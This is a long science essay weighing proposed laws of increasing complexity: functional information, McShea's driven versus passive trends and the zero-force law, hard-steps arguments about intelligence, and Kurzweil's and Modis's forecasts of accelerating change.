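Nucleosynthesis, the making of atomic nuclei, is the oldest of the three main cases. Stars begin mostly as hydrogen and helium. They fuse hydrogen into helium, and many go on to fuse helium into carbon and carbon into magnesium and other elements. Each stage can begin only after the one before it. Exploding stars and colliding neutron stars produce the rest, bringing the total to more than 100 elements and about 2,000 isotopes (versions of an element with different numbers of neutrons).

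Mineral evolution is Hazen's own field. The first 20 or so minerals condensed from gas cooling around ageing stars. They became part of the dust that formed planets, which then melted them, squeezed them and soaked them in water. Each new process, including biological ones on Earth, could make minerals that had not existed before. Mineralogists now recognise more than 5,900 species and may have another 3,500 to find. The average mineral has also become chemically and structurally more complex over billions of years.

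Darwinian selection sorts living things. Wong and colleagues take the Great Oxidation Event as their model case. Ancient cyanobacteria released oxygen as a by-product of photosynthesis, and the gas eventually rose from less than a hundred-thousandth of its present level to a fifth of the air. Oxygen gave life a new ingredient and a new source of energy, but it also attacks living tissue, so it changed which organisms survived.

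Variety grows in all three histories, but variety is not the same as functional information. Nobody has worked out what fraction of possible minerals lasts as well as quartz, and the figure of 5,900 species does not help to calculate it. The two quantities can even move in opposite directions. Iron has one of the most stable nuclei, so if all nuclei reached their most stable form, nearly all matter would become iron or its close neighbours. Functional information for stability would then be close to its maximum, but only a few elements would remain. Wong and colleagues attribute the variety of elements to barriers that prevent this, such as the electrical repulsion between nuclei, so in this case variety depends on selection being incomplete.

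### What the "if" leaves open

Under the proposed law, a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. The law makes no prediction where this condition fails. Quanta Magazine introduces the proposal in stronger terms, as a law under which complexity rises about as inexorably as entropy does.

Wong and colleagues accept that evolution can slow down or stop. Mineral evolution nearly stops when a planet freezes, and life may change little for long periods in an unchanging environment. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues add in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* (2024) that some evolving systems, such as atoms and minerals, seem to be bounded, so their complexity may level off. They agree that most of the universe has low complexity.

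The law also does not specify which function selection will favour, which matters for the most obvious counterexample, parasites. In *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne points out that tapeworms have lost their digestive system and many of their senses, and are by any measure simpler than their ancestors. He regards this as an immediate refutation. It does refute the idea that natural selection always makes organisms more complex. But the 2023 paper allows that when selection favours a shorter genome, an organism may lose some functions while functional information for the selected function still increases. A tapeworm could be better at living in an intestine than nearly any other arrangement of the same material.

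This defence has a cost. If a tapeworm that loses its gut counts as an example of the law, then the law is not about complexity in the ordinary sense of many different interacting parts. Yet Wong and colleagues compare it closely with an earlier proposed "law of increasing complexity", and they present it as an account of why the universe becomes more complex. The conditional law may be safe, but it does not establish the trend claim or the inevitability claim. (Whether selection is even the main reason why some organisms have become more complex is a separate question in biology.)

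The law also doesn't imply that minds are inevitable. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought humanlike intelligence "utterly improbable" because it arose only once in the tree of life. Quanta Magazine suggests that the new law might be evidence against his view. But intelligence is one function among countless others, and nothing in the law favours it or any particular goal for an AI. Hazen and Wong don't claim that it does. Hazen compares the law to gravity, which made planets and therefore life possible without having life as its purpose. The 2024 reply also notes that the original paper never attached objective moral value to having more functional information, so that paper does not make the duty claim.

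### Law or tautology

Selection for a function means that arrangements which perform it well are more likely to remain. Arrangements that perform better have, by definition, more functional information. So functional information for the selected function increases whenever selection succeeds, and no observation of stars or minerals is needed to establish this. The paper's definition of an evolving system makes the argument more circular. The definition requires a system of many interacting parts to show an increase over time in "diversity, distribution, and patterned behavior", so evolving systems grow more diverse and patterned by definition.

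Michael Timothy Bennett's *Why Does Life Exist?* (2026) turns part of the argument into a theorem. It considers systems that each have a policy, a set of commitments that leaves them able to cope with some future demands but not others. Suppose 10 demands have not yet come up, and every combination of them is equally likely to arrive. A policy that can cope with 7 survives only if none of the other 3 arrives, which has a chance of 1 in 8. A policy that can cope with 8 has a chance of 1 in 4.

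Now suppose that three quarters of the policies can cope with 7 demands and one quarter with 8. The 7-demand policies have 0 bits of functional information because every policy does at least as well, and the 8-demand policies have 2 bits because only a quarter do as well. The average is 0.5 bits before the demands arrive and 0.8 bits among the survivors.

Bennett calls this a survivorship-bias theorem. He accepts that the average would rise for any trait that helps survival, but he thinks the claim that survival depends on keeping options open is substantive. Complexity does not appear in the formula. He treats it separately because complex things have more parts that can break, so they can last only if they repair themselves. In his illustration, each part has a 2 per cent chance of failing at every step. A system with 3 essential parts and no repair has a 94 per cent chance of surviving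 a step, and one with 12 parts has a 78 per cent chance. If the 12-part system can repair one failure per step, its chance rises to about 98 per cent.

A law can be useful even if it can be derived. Physicists can derive the second law of thermodynamics, more or less, by counting arrangements, and Coyne describes Darwin's principle as a syllogism: if heritable variants differ in how many copies they leave, the more successful ones become more common. Both are useful because scientists can combine them with measured quantities, such as heat, temperature and numbers of offspring.

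The more damaging problem is that the law seems to be false if it requires only that configurations undergo selection, not that selection succeeds. The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch stresses that evolution depends on mutation and chance as well as selection. His paper *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (Lynch, 2025) accuses the proposal and a related theory of ignoring a century of work on how these forces interact. If the 25-letter RNA strands in the earlier example copied themselves but got one letter in ten wrong, only about 7 per cent of copies would be perfect. The best binder would have to make about 14 times as many copies as its rivals just to keep its share of the population. If it made only five times as many, it would disappear despite strong selection in its favour. Functional information could therefore fall even though many configurations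 had undergone selection for a function.

Wong and colleagues could reply that selection which loses to copying errors is not selection in their sense, but that would make the law true by definition. They could instead say that selection tends to raise functional information unless mutation and chance overwhelm it. That is true and informative, but population geneticists already have detailed theory about when selection prevails. The new law's contribution would be to extend the claim to things that do not reproduce.

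Lynch's other criticisms vary in strength. Coyne quotes him as saying that the law "fails to even provide useful definitions of function and information". The definition of information is exact, but "function" is vague. Lynch also claims the authors believe that natural selection relentlessly pursues complexity. But in replying to an earlier critic, Meredith Root-Bernstein of the French natural history museum, they explicitly rejected any agent that drives nature towards a goal.

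### Who decides what counts as a function

The letter *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity* (Root-Bernstein, 2024) prompted that reply in part by objecting to the phrase "selection for". Wong and colleagues call the disagreement a matter of semantics. In their view, information doesn't drive evolution, just as mass doesn't drive gravity, and information and mass are both quantities that help describe a regularity.

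They also argue that functional information can depend on context without being subjective. Once somebody has specified a function, an environment and a list of possible arrangements, the fraction of arrangements that can perform the function is a fact. This answer is good as far as it goes, since speed also depends on what it is measured against and is not a matter of opinion.

*Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) notes that functional information applies once a function is given, so someone still has to specify the function. Biology offers a natural choice, because some traits help organisms leave descendants and others do not. For a mineral, the only obvious function is to persist. Persistence requires no observer, but choosing it leaves the claim with little content, because saying that the minerals we find are the ones that formed and did not fall apart is close to saying that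 they exist.

Thomas and colleagues offer a compromise. They accept selection for function as a way of describing systems that have variation and persistence but no clear line of descent, such as tumours, microbial communities and prebiotic chemistry, but not as a new process or a general theory of evolution. They also restrict it to cases where several configurations exist side by side, so that one can compare how long they last, and say it does not suit unique systems such as the biosphere. This conflicts with the 2024 reply, in which Wong and colleagues say that the functional information of the biosphere has "clearly increased" since life began. If Thomas and colleagues are right, the framework also cannot support a claim about the history of the whole universe, because we can observe only one.

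### Measuring the fraction

Functional information is practical to calculate when there are few possible arrangements or when an experiment can sample them well. For example, *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) reports 1.34 bits for the strands that a simulated primitive cell needs to be viable. This value would result if about 63 of the 160 simulated strands worked. The full set of possible strands was far too large to search.

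Wong and colleagues admit that the calculation is not currently feasible for most complex evolving systems. It requires knowing how well every possible arrangement performs, including those nobody has seen. Hazen told Quanta Magazine that there is no way to quantify functional information even for a single living cell. He does not think this is fatal to the proposal, because engineers can steer spacecraft through the asteroid belt even though nobody can calculate its exact motions.

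The comparison makes the theory look better than it is, because astronomers know the equations for the asteroid belt and can check an approximation by tracking an asteroid, while nobody has a comparable check for a cell. The obvious shortcut is to count the DNA letters that natural selection protects and allow two bits for each, but this can be badly wrong. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, test it on a model genome of 5 million letters in which every letter affects the usefulness of every other. Evolution stops after about 17 beneficial mutations, when every possible single change is harmful. The shortcut then gives 10 million bits, although selection has left nearly all of the letters unchanged. The final genome is better than its roughly 15 million one-letter neighbours, which suggests that it belongs to about the best 1 in 15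 million of all genomes, or only about 24 bits by Szostak's formula. Real genomes lie somewhere between this extreme and the case where letters act independently, and biologists do not know exactly where.

Another difficulty is that the set of possibilities may change. Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Biological arrow of time*, argue that major steps in evolution, such as the origin of cells with nuclei, expand the space of what organisms can be. The complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman goes further, and thinks nobody can list in advance what the biosphere might produce. He welcomes the proposed law, but his view makes it harder to apply, because F(E) is a fraction of all possible arrangements, which in his view nobody can list.

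### A prediction that could fail

Sara Walker, an astrobiologist at Arizona State University who helped develop a rival approach called assembly theory, told Quanta Magazine that "there is no way to test it objectively". She asked what an experiment would look for and how one would control it. A reviewer of the 2026 book for Publishers Weekly (2026) similarly wrote that Hazen and Wong think a natural law should explain and predict but struggle to show that theirs does.

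The most specific proposed test concerns Titan, Saturn's largest moon. Sunlight breaks up methane in Titan's atmosphere, releasing hydrogen and leading to compounds such as acetylene. Spacecraft data suggest that something at the surface is absorbing hydrogen, which scientists had not expected. Wong and colleagues suggest that acetylene on the surface may form graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that absorbs hydrogen well. If the stored hydrogen then reacted to make new methane, graphene would help preserve the atmosphere that produced it. They propose that the system could have undergone selection for storing hydrogen. NASA's Dragonfly, a rotorcraft with instruments for analysing the surface, could look for the graphene.

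Neither result would settle much. If Dragonfly found graphene, ordinary chemistry might explain it, and the discovery would not show that graphene had lasted because it stored hydrogen. If it found none, defenders of the law could say that selection on Titan was too weak, as Wong and colleagues already say of the gases in its atmosphere. Their paper presents graphene only as one possible outcome consistent with the law. A real test would need independent evidence that selection for storing hydrogen was operating. Finding that functional information had not increased would then count against the law.

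Laboratory chemistry offers a better chance to test the law. Wong and colleagues suggest that evolution should speed up when experimenters add more kinds of parts, generate more combinations or strengthen selection, for example by wetting and drying a mixture more often. If a mixture is small enough for chemists to measure F(E), they could predict the size of the effect beforehand, and the experiment could prove the prediction wrong. A correct prediction would support the law for that mixture and function, but it would be far from establishing a law of the universe.

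## Whether evolution is driven toward complexity or drifts there

Biologists agree that some living things are far more complex than anything alive three billion years ago, but they dispute whether anything pushed life in that direction. The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea calls a trend driven if lineages gain complexity more often than they lose it. He calls it passive if gains and losses are equally common and the average rises only because there is a limit to how simple an organism can be. The inevitability claim depends heavily on which kind of trend occurred, because only a driven trend gives any reason to expect a lineage's next change to increase complexity.

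### The drunkard's walk

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould popularised the passive explanation in *Full House* (1996) with the example of a drunkard staggering between the wall of a bar and the gutter. Each step is as likely to take him toward the wall as away from it, but he can't pass through the wall, so he eventually ends up in the gutter. The wall stands for the simplest organism that can stay alive. Life began next to this wall, so it had room to spread only toward greater complexity. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* quotes Gould calling the growing complexity of the most complex creatures "a passive consequence of growth in a system with no directional bias".

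Without a wall, a walker who takes n random steps of one metre ends up, on average, where he started, with a standard deviation of √n metres. With a wall at the starting point, the positions that would have been behind it are mirrored in front of it, so his average distance from the wall is about √(2n/π) metres, or 0.8 × √n. That is 8 metres after 100 steps and 80 metres after 10,000, although he is equally likely to step either way except when he is touching the wall.

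If a thousand drunkards set out, about 9 per cent of them are still within 10 metres of the wall after 10,000 steps, more than in any other strip of that width, while the farthest is typically about 340 metres away. With only ten drunkards, the farthest would typically be about 180 metres away, so the greatest distance grows with the number of walkers as well as with time. Life on Earth looks fairly similar, in that bacteria are still everywhere and a few lineages have become far more complex than the earliest life.

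A weak bias is hard to spot at first. If 51 per cent of steps led away from the wall, the average distance after 100 steps would be 9 metres instead of 8. After 10,000 steps it would be about 225 metres instead of 80, because the effect of bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the effect of drift grows only in proportion to the square root of that number.

### Three tests and what they found

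McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, defines complexity as the number of different kinds of part or interaction in an animal, or how much its parts differ. On this definition a dead animal is as complex as a living one. He and other palaeobiologists use three tests to tell a driven trend from a passive one:

- Watch the simplest member of a group that is growing more diverse. If even the simplest becomes more complex, something is probably pushing the whole group. If it stays as it was, the trend could be driven or passive.
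- Compare ancestors with their descendants, well away from the lower limit. Gains should outnumber losses only if there is a bias.
- Look at the spread of complexity within subgroups. A wall gives the whole group a long tail of complex species, but a subgroup far from the wall should be roughly symmetrical. If the subgroups have the same long tail, something is probably pushing each of them.

McShea measured the complexity of backbones by how much their vertebrae differ from one another. He compared about 30 modern mammals with their ancestors, measuring the vertebrae in six dimensions, according to The University Record's *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says*. The animals were squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins. Discover's *Onward and Upward?* puts the gap between ancestor and descendant at about 30 million years. Most comparisons showed no significant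 change in complexity, and losses offset the few gains.

George Boyajian and Tim Lutz got the same result from ammonoids, extinct molluscs with spiral shells. They measured how intricately the walls inside the shell folded in 615 genera. The most intricate walls belong to later ammonoids, but a descendant was as likely to be simpler than its ancestor as more intricate. According to Discover, the intricate genera did not survive longer than the others, so selection apparently did not favour intricacy.

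Crustaceans are the best case for a driven trend. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, measured how much the limbs differ along the body in 66 fossil groups and found a clear rise over time. They then matched 12 extinct groups from the Paleozoic (which ended about 250 million years ago) with living relatives. The living group was more complex in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on the measure. If either group in a pair were equally likely to be more complex, a result of 10 or more would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. New groups also tended to be more complex than the average of their day, and those that died out tended to have more limbs of the same kind. This is good evidence of a driven trend within one large group, but Adamowicz warned, in remarks carried by Science 2.0, that the trend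 "does not describe the history of all life", because bacteria are very simple and among the most successful living things.

Later work on mammal backbones complicates McShea's result. Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, counted the vertebrae in each region of the spine in 1,136 living species and estimated the counts of their ancestors from the family tree. Gains in complexity significantly outnumbered losses. But only about 25 to 32 per cent of the skew in the data came from skew within subgroups, and they conclude that the trend is mainly passive with some driven parts. The ancestral counts are also estimates rather than measurements from fossils, and such estimates are least reliable when there has been a trend.

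Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019), in *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, studied fossils of 15 extinct relatives of mammals, along with 35 living mammals. They fitted seven models of how the complexity of the backbone changed. The random walk and the steady climb fit worst. The best-fitting model had two jumps, one among the cynodonts, the group from which mammals came, and a smaller one in the branch of mammals that includes primates, rodents and whales. Jones and colleagues suspect that a more active metabolism caused the first jump. If so, part of the rise came from a particular change in how some animals lived, rather than from aimless drift or a general push toward complexity.

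Complexity can also be counted by levels of nesting, such as cells inside animals and animals inside colonies. The largest number of levels has certainly risen since the first cells. *Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life* (Marcot and McShea, 2015) used family trees from across the tree of life to test whether groups gain levels more easily than they lose them. Most of the analyses could not rule out equal rates, and the results for several groups leaned toward loss.

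No one has run such a test on life as a whole. Biologists can compare all animals by their number of cell types, which rose early in animal history. But McShea points out that vertebrates, and especially humans, have been studied far more closely than other animals, so the human count is probably inflated. His verdict in 1996 was "an emphatic agnosticism", and *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* remarks that the shift toward measurement he called for has still not happened. The fossils now show that a driven trend is possible, but not that life in general has one.

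### The zero-force law

McShea also thinks that evolution is biased toward complexity even where selection does nothing. McShea and Brandon (2010), in *The Zero-Force Evolutionary Law*, illustrate this with a new picket fence whose pickets are all identical. Pollen stains one, a passing animal chips the paint of another, and a third rots where it touches the ground. The pickets become more and more different from one another, although nothing favors difference. If each picket became one shade lighter or darker at random every year, the typical difference from the average would be 5 shades after 25 years and 10 shades after a century.

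The same should happen to repeated parts of a body. Two copies of a gene, or two pairs of legs, start out alike and then diverge as different mutations affect each. According to the law, diversity and complexity tend to increase wherever there is variation and heredity, and selection or other constraints can strengthen or overwhelm this tendency. Unlike the drunkard's walk, the law doesn't depend on a wall, because each lineage has its own upward bias, just as each fence does. McShea and Brandon therefore think the real puzzle is why organisms are not more complex than they are.

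In its strict form, the law is that diversity and complexity will increase on average where no selection, other force or constraint acts on them. *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law* (Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues, 2012) describes an apparent counterexample, a population in which half the copies of a gene are one version and half another, with no mutation and no advantage to either. Chance shifts the proportions every generation until one version disappears, so variety falls. McShea and Brandon reply that a lack of mutation is a constraint, so the strict form doesn't apply. But they also count mutation as a force, which the strict form excludes too, so it can't apply to any population, with or without mutation. If they allow a little mutation, the law applies but is false in this case, because variety still usually falls from an even split.

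The philosopher Mohan Matthen, reviewing *Biology's First Law*, the book that introduced the law, accepts that accidents often make things more different from one another but says nobody knows how strong the tendency is. He adds that accidents can also even things out, as when weather fades a painted wall to one colour. In *Drosophila mutants suggest a strong drive toward complexity in evolution*, Fleming and McShea looked for the tendency in fruit-fly mutants and think it is strong. Laboratory flies suit this search because people protect them from much of natural selection, but that also means the result concerns the changes that mutation supplies, most of which would not last in the wild.

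Even if the zero-force law is right, it gives no reason to expect intelligence. McShea and Brandon say that complexity in their sense has nothing to do with the ability to compute or think. A useless or harmful difference between two parts adds as much complexity as a useful one. A random mutation that made some of an animal's brain cells behave differently from the rest would raise its complexity, but would be more likely to reduce its intelligence than to increase it. Functional information, by contrast, counts only arrangements that do a job.

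Selection and drift can also raise complexity at different stages. Butterworth, Rogers and Wills (2026), in *Evolutionary path dependence of semantic complexity*, modelled an animal whose pairs of legs must walk, gather food and handle it, and whose fitness depends on the job it does worst. At first all the legs are alike. Mutations can let one pair differ from the rest, and selection favours this when that pair specialises usefully. Once the animal is as fit as it can be, further differences bring no benefit, but they still accumulate, because more of the equally fit forms are complex than simple (the model assumes that extra complexity barely reduces fitness). Lineages that specialise badly at first need more complexity to become equally fit, so in this model the more complex of two equally fit animals may be the one that began by specialising badly.

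### Losing complexity

Evolution often removes parts. Tapeworms have lost their gut, and vertebrate skulls have tended to lose bones over time. *Henneguya salminicola*, a parasite of salmon and a distant relative of jellyfish, has lost the DNA in its mitochondria, the structures that most animal cells use to get energy from oxygen.

Bacteria that move into other cells lose many of their genes. *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids, has a genome of about 640,000 base pairs, while its relative *E. coli* has about 4.6 million. The aphid supplies much of what *Buchnera* would otherwise have to make, so mutations that disable the genes it no longer needs do little harm, and those genes eventually disappear. Mitochondria evolved from free-living bacteria, and in humans they keep only 37 genes of their own.

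Complexity can also be gained and lost in the same event. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion grew simpler as the cell that contained it grew more complex. In *Three Trends in the History of Life*, McShea (2016) describes a general pattern in which organisms have gained levels of organisation and more kinds of part just below the level of the whole, while their smallest parts have become simpler. Whether complexity rose can therefore depend on whether one counts cell types in an animal or structures in a cell.

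Maureen O'Malley, Jeremy Wideman and Iñaki Ruiz-Trillo argued in *Losing Complexity* (2016) that simplification is common across the tree of life and that some major groups diversified because of it. This undermines the view that evolution generally increases complexity, with a few parasites as exceptions. Complexity may still ratchet up in some cases. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* describes the theory of constructive neutral evolution, in which useless parts accumulate by chance and useful parts come to depend on them, so removing them becomes harmful. The same paper describes the causes of the rise in maximum complexity as "highly debated".

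### Replaying the tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, and letting it run again. He thought that different animals would survive by luck, and that nothing like humans would appear. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that the same traits evolve repeatedly. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, and crustaceans have evolved a crab-like body at least five times. Conway Morris thinks that intelligence is another such trait, and points to clever animals that are only distantly related, such as dolphins and crows.

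A long experiment on bacteria supports both views. Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown 12 populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor since 1988, and they have changed in parallel in many ways, such as faster growth and larger cells. But after about 31,500 generations, only one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted that population from frozen samples. The ability evolved again only in samples from generation 20,000 or later, so it depended on an earlier mutation whose later importance was not apparent when it arose.

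Convergence is good evidence that a trait is useful and within reach of the animals that evolved it. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if life started over. Crabs evolved repeatedly from other crustaceans, which already had shells and legs, and dolphins, crows and humans all inherited nerve cells and a brain from a common ancestor. Technological intelligence has appeared once, and nobody knows how often the whole sequence from chemistry to brains would repeat.

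### Hard steps

In 1983, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter approached that question through timing. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years, and intelligent life appeared on Earth roughly halfway through. The time a star takes to use up its hydrogen has no obvious connection to the time evolution takes to produce intelligence, so it would be a coincidence if the two were usually similar. If evolution usually needed much less time than stars last, intelligence should have appeared much earlier on Earth. Carter concluded that it usually needs much more, so nearly all planets run out of time and Earth is a rare exception.

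He attributed the long wait to a series of improbable events, now called hard steps, that must happen in order. The usual candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, animals, and human intelligence.

Suppose there are four hard steps, and that each, once its turn comes, has about a 1 per cent chance of happening within the time T that a planet stays habitable. The chance that all four happen is about 0.01⁴ ÷ 24, or 1 in 2.4 billion. (Four events can occur in 24 different orders, and only one will do.)

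On the rare planets where n hard steps happen within a habitable period of length T, the chance that the last one has happened by time t is (t/T)ⁿ, so on average it comes n/(n + 1) of the way through the period. Earth has been habitable for up to 4.5 billion years and may become too hot for complex life in about another billion. In that case, humans appeared about 82 per cent of the way through, which fits four or five hard steps. If Earth has 1.5 billion years left, three steps fit better. Carter, who took the Sun's whole life as the habitable period, thought there were only one or two.

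The formula (t/T)ⁿ does not depend on how difficult the steps are. Earth's timeline would look much the same whether each step had a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million, so it may suggest how many hard steps there were but not how rare intelligence is.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady and colleagues argue that the steps may not have been hard. A step that seems to have happened once may have happened several times, but the other lineages died out without a trace. Or the first lineage to take it may have prevented others from doing so. They also argue that the planet's history affected the pace of evolution. Animals need oxygen, for instance, and for most of Earth's history there was too little of it. On their account, humans appeared soon after conditions allowed, without extraordinary luck.

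Fossils give this some support. Payne (2009) found that the maximum size of living things grew in two big steps, each during or slightly after a rise in oxygen. Payne infers that life already had the potential to grow larger and did so soon after the environment permitted. But each step also required a major innovation, first the cell with a nucleus and then the many-celled body. Oxygen could have helped these innovations spread without making them likely to arise. Living things produced the oxygen through a kind of photosynthesis that is a candidate hard step.

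Mills and colleagues weaken the argument that intelligence must be rare, but its probability remains unknown, and they do not show that it was bound to appear.

### Looking back from a complex lineage

The probability is hard to learn from Earth because of an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises when only certain places can contain an observer. Suppose only one in a billion planets with life ever produces astronomers. All of those astronomers can trace their ancestors back through simpler and simpler creatures to something like a microbe. Astronomers would find the same thing if half of all planets with life produced them, so finding such a lineage on Earth gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis.

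Some philosophers hold that our existence is evidence for theories that imply many observers, which would favour the view that intelligence is common. Others reject this reasoning, partly because it would let people become confident that the universe is crowded without looking at it.

Our own ancestry is also a biased sample of life on Earth. Gould used horses to show how such a bias works. Horses of many sizes evolved, and some lineages shrank, but textbooks long showed a steady increase in size from the earliest horses to today's much larger ones. If the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had been the only survivor, nobody would have drawn a trend toward large size. Chaisson's curve of energy use likewise follows the path to humankind and leaves out the lineages that evolved in other directions.

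Evidence about whether complexity had to rise must therefore come from cases that our existence does not guarantee. The 12 pairs of crustaceans qualify, because humans would be here whichever way their legs had evolved. Octopuses are also useful because their large brains evolved separately from ours, although on the same planet and with the same oxygen. Other planets with life would be far better evidence, but we have not found any so far.

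A modest version of the inevitability claim holds for life. If organisms start close to the simplest possible form, keep diversifying and are not wiped out, the most complex of them will probably become more complex, because even an unbiased random walk tends to have this effect. The increase need not continue forever. McShea notes that the number of limb types in aquatic arthropods rose for about half of their history and then levelled off, which suggests an upper limit. Random spreading also does not guarantee the largest changes, since bacteria and similar cells were the only organisms on Earth for well over a billion years before cells with nuclei appeared.

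The stronger claim, that evolution was bound to produce minds, requires a bias toward intelligence in particular. The fossil tests described here measured backbones, shells and legs, and showed a general push toward complexity in only some groups. McShea pointed out in 1994 that if the trend toward larger brains among primates was passive, large-brained species such as ours would be as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

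## Accelerating change and forecasts of a peak in complexity

Some writers think the great changes in history, from the first cells to the computer, have come at shorter and shorter intervals. This differs from a random walk that starts next to a wall, where the average distance from the wall grows ever more slowly. If one pattern of acceleration really ran through billions of years, it would need a common cause, which would be good support for the inevitability claim. One forecaster has also concluded from the dates of these changes that complexity is about to peak.

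### Kurzweil's six epochs

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives the best-known account of accelerating change. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, divides history by where information is stored:

1. Physics and chemistry: in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology: in DNA.
3. Brains: in patterns of nerve cells.
4. Technology: in the designs of hardware and software.
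5. The merger of technology with human intelligence.
6. "The Universe Wakes Up": intelligence, by now mostly nonbiological, spreads through the cosmos and reorganises matter and energy for computation.

Each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the last one to create the next. DNA built brains, for example, and brains designed computers. Each new method works faster. Kurzweil estimates that the most advanced mammals gained about a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, whereas computers were doubling in capacity roughly every year. He calls this acceleration the law of accelerating returns, and he regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In 2005 he thought that the rate at which people replace their basic technical methods was doubling every decade. At that pace, progress in the 21st century would equal roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the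 year 2000. He expects the Singularity, a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, around 2045.

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), keeps the epochs and the date but narrows the law to say that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, or one doubling every 16 months. If computing power per dollar had doubled every year, as he said in 2005, the gain would have been more than 200,000-fold. The growth has been exponential, but slower than he thought. These figures cover only the price of computation, so they do not show that DNA, brains and computers all follow one law.

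In the 2024 book, the sixth epoch turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter organised for the densest possible computation. Kurzweil called this the ultimate destiny of the universe in 2005, so he supports both the inevitability claim and the carrier claim. His carrier is a merged civilisation of humans and machines, because he expects AI to extend people's minds rather than compete with them. But he also warns that new technology could cause a devastating pandemic or another existential catastrophe. If such an event could prevent the sixth epoch, the epoch is not inevitable.

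### Fitting a curve to milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for a single law is a chart of major events that plots the time from each event to the next against the dates. On this chart, two billion years separate the origin of life from cells with nuclei, and 14 years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. To show that the pattern did not depend on his own choice of events, he plotted 15 lists together, some from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line.

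Kurzweil describes this growth as exponential, but Korotayev (2018) points out in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that the milestones fit a hyperbola. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. One that grows hyperbolically doubles each time the time left before a certain date halves, so it becomes infinite on that date.

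Korotayev used a technique of the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who turned each gap into a rate. The Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution are 314 years apart on the list that Korotayev analysed, so the rate between them was 1/314 of a milestone per year. The best fit to all 27 milestones was:

milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

For the Renaissance, which the list dates to about 1461, the formula gives one milestone per 277 years, reasonably close to the real figure. It gives one per thousand years around AD 29 and one per century around 1829. Panov had compiled his own list of "biospheric revolutions", which *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) still uses. Korotayev's fit to that list gave nearly the same formula, with 2027 as the final date. Panov himself had calculated 2004 using a different method.

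Korotayev argues that the pattern is real because the two lists share no sources, with the first relying on Western works and Panov's mostly on Russian ones. He also offers a possible mechanism, in which more people meant more inventors, and better technology could feed more people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that world population had also followed a hyperbola, which would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Alexey Fomin calculated that since the appearance of humans, population had grown by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, and that the gaps had shrunk by about the same factor.

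World population stopped growing hyperbolically in the early 1970s, and the Friday on which von Foerster calculated it would become infinite has passed without a population explosion. Korotayev never expected one, because he takes the date at which such a curve becomes infinite as a sign that the trend is about to reverse. He thinks evolution on Earth had already begun to slow some decades earlier. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* also compares the milestones with population and concludes that the acceleration will probably not last. An interviewee in Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked* puts the turning point in 2018 and expects another wave of acceleration to begin in 2030 and reach its turning point around 2106.

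### Modis's forecast of a peak

The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the 28 milestones that Kurzweil used and drew the opposite conclusion from them. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. In his example, the ceiling is 100, and the S-curve is at 11.9 when the exponential reaches 13.5, so it would take good measurements to tell them apart. When the exponential reaches 100, the S-curve is only at 50.

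Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off but says that new ones replace them, and that the overall limit lies beyond the Singularity. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves is part of a larger S-curve. Chaisson also suspects that his energy curve is a sum of S-curves. Modis's point is reasonable for finite systems in general, but it does not establish where the ceiling is, and his estimates of ceilings have been too low. In 2012 he expected Internet use outside the United States and Europe to rise from 18 to 33 per cent of people in ten years, then pause until poorer countries had built more infrastructure. In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that smartphones and social media connected most of the world's population.

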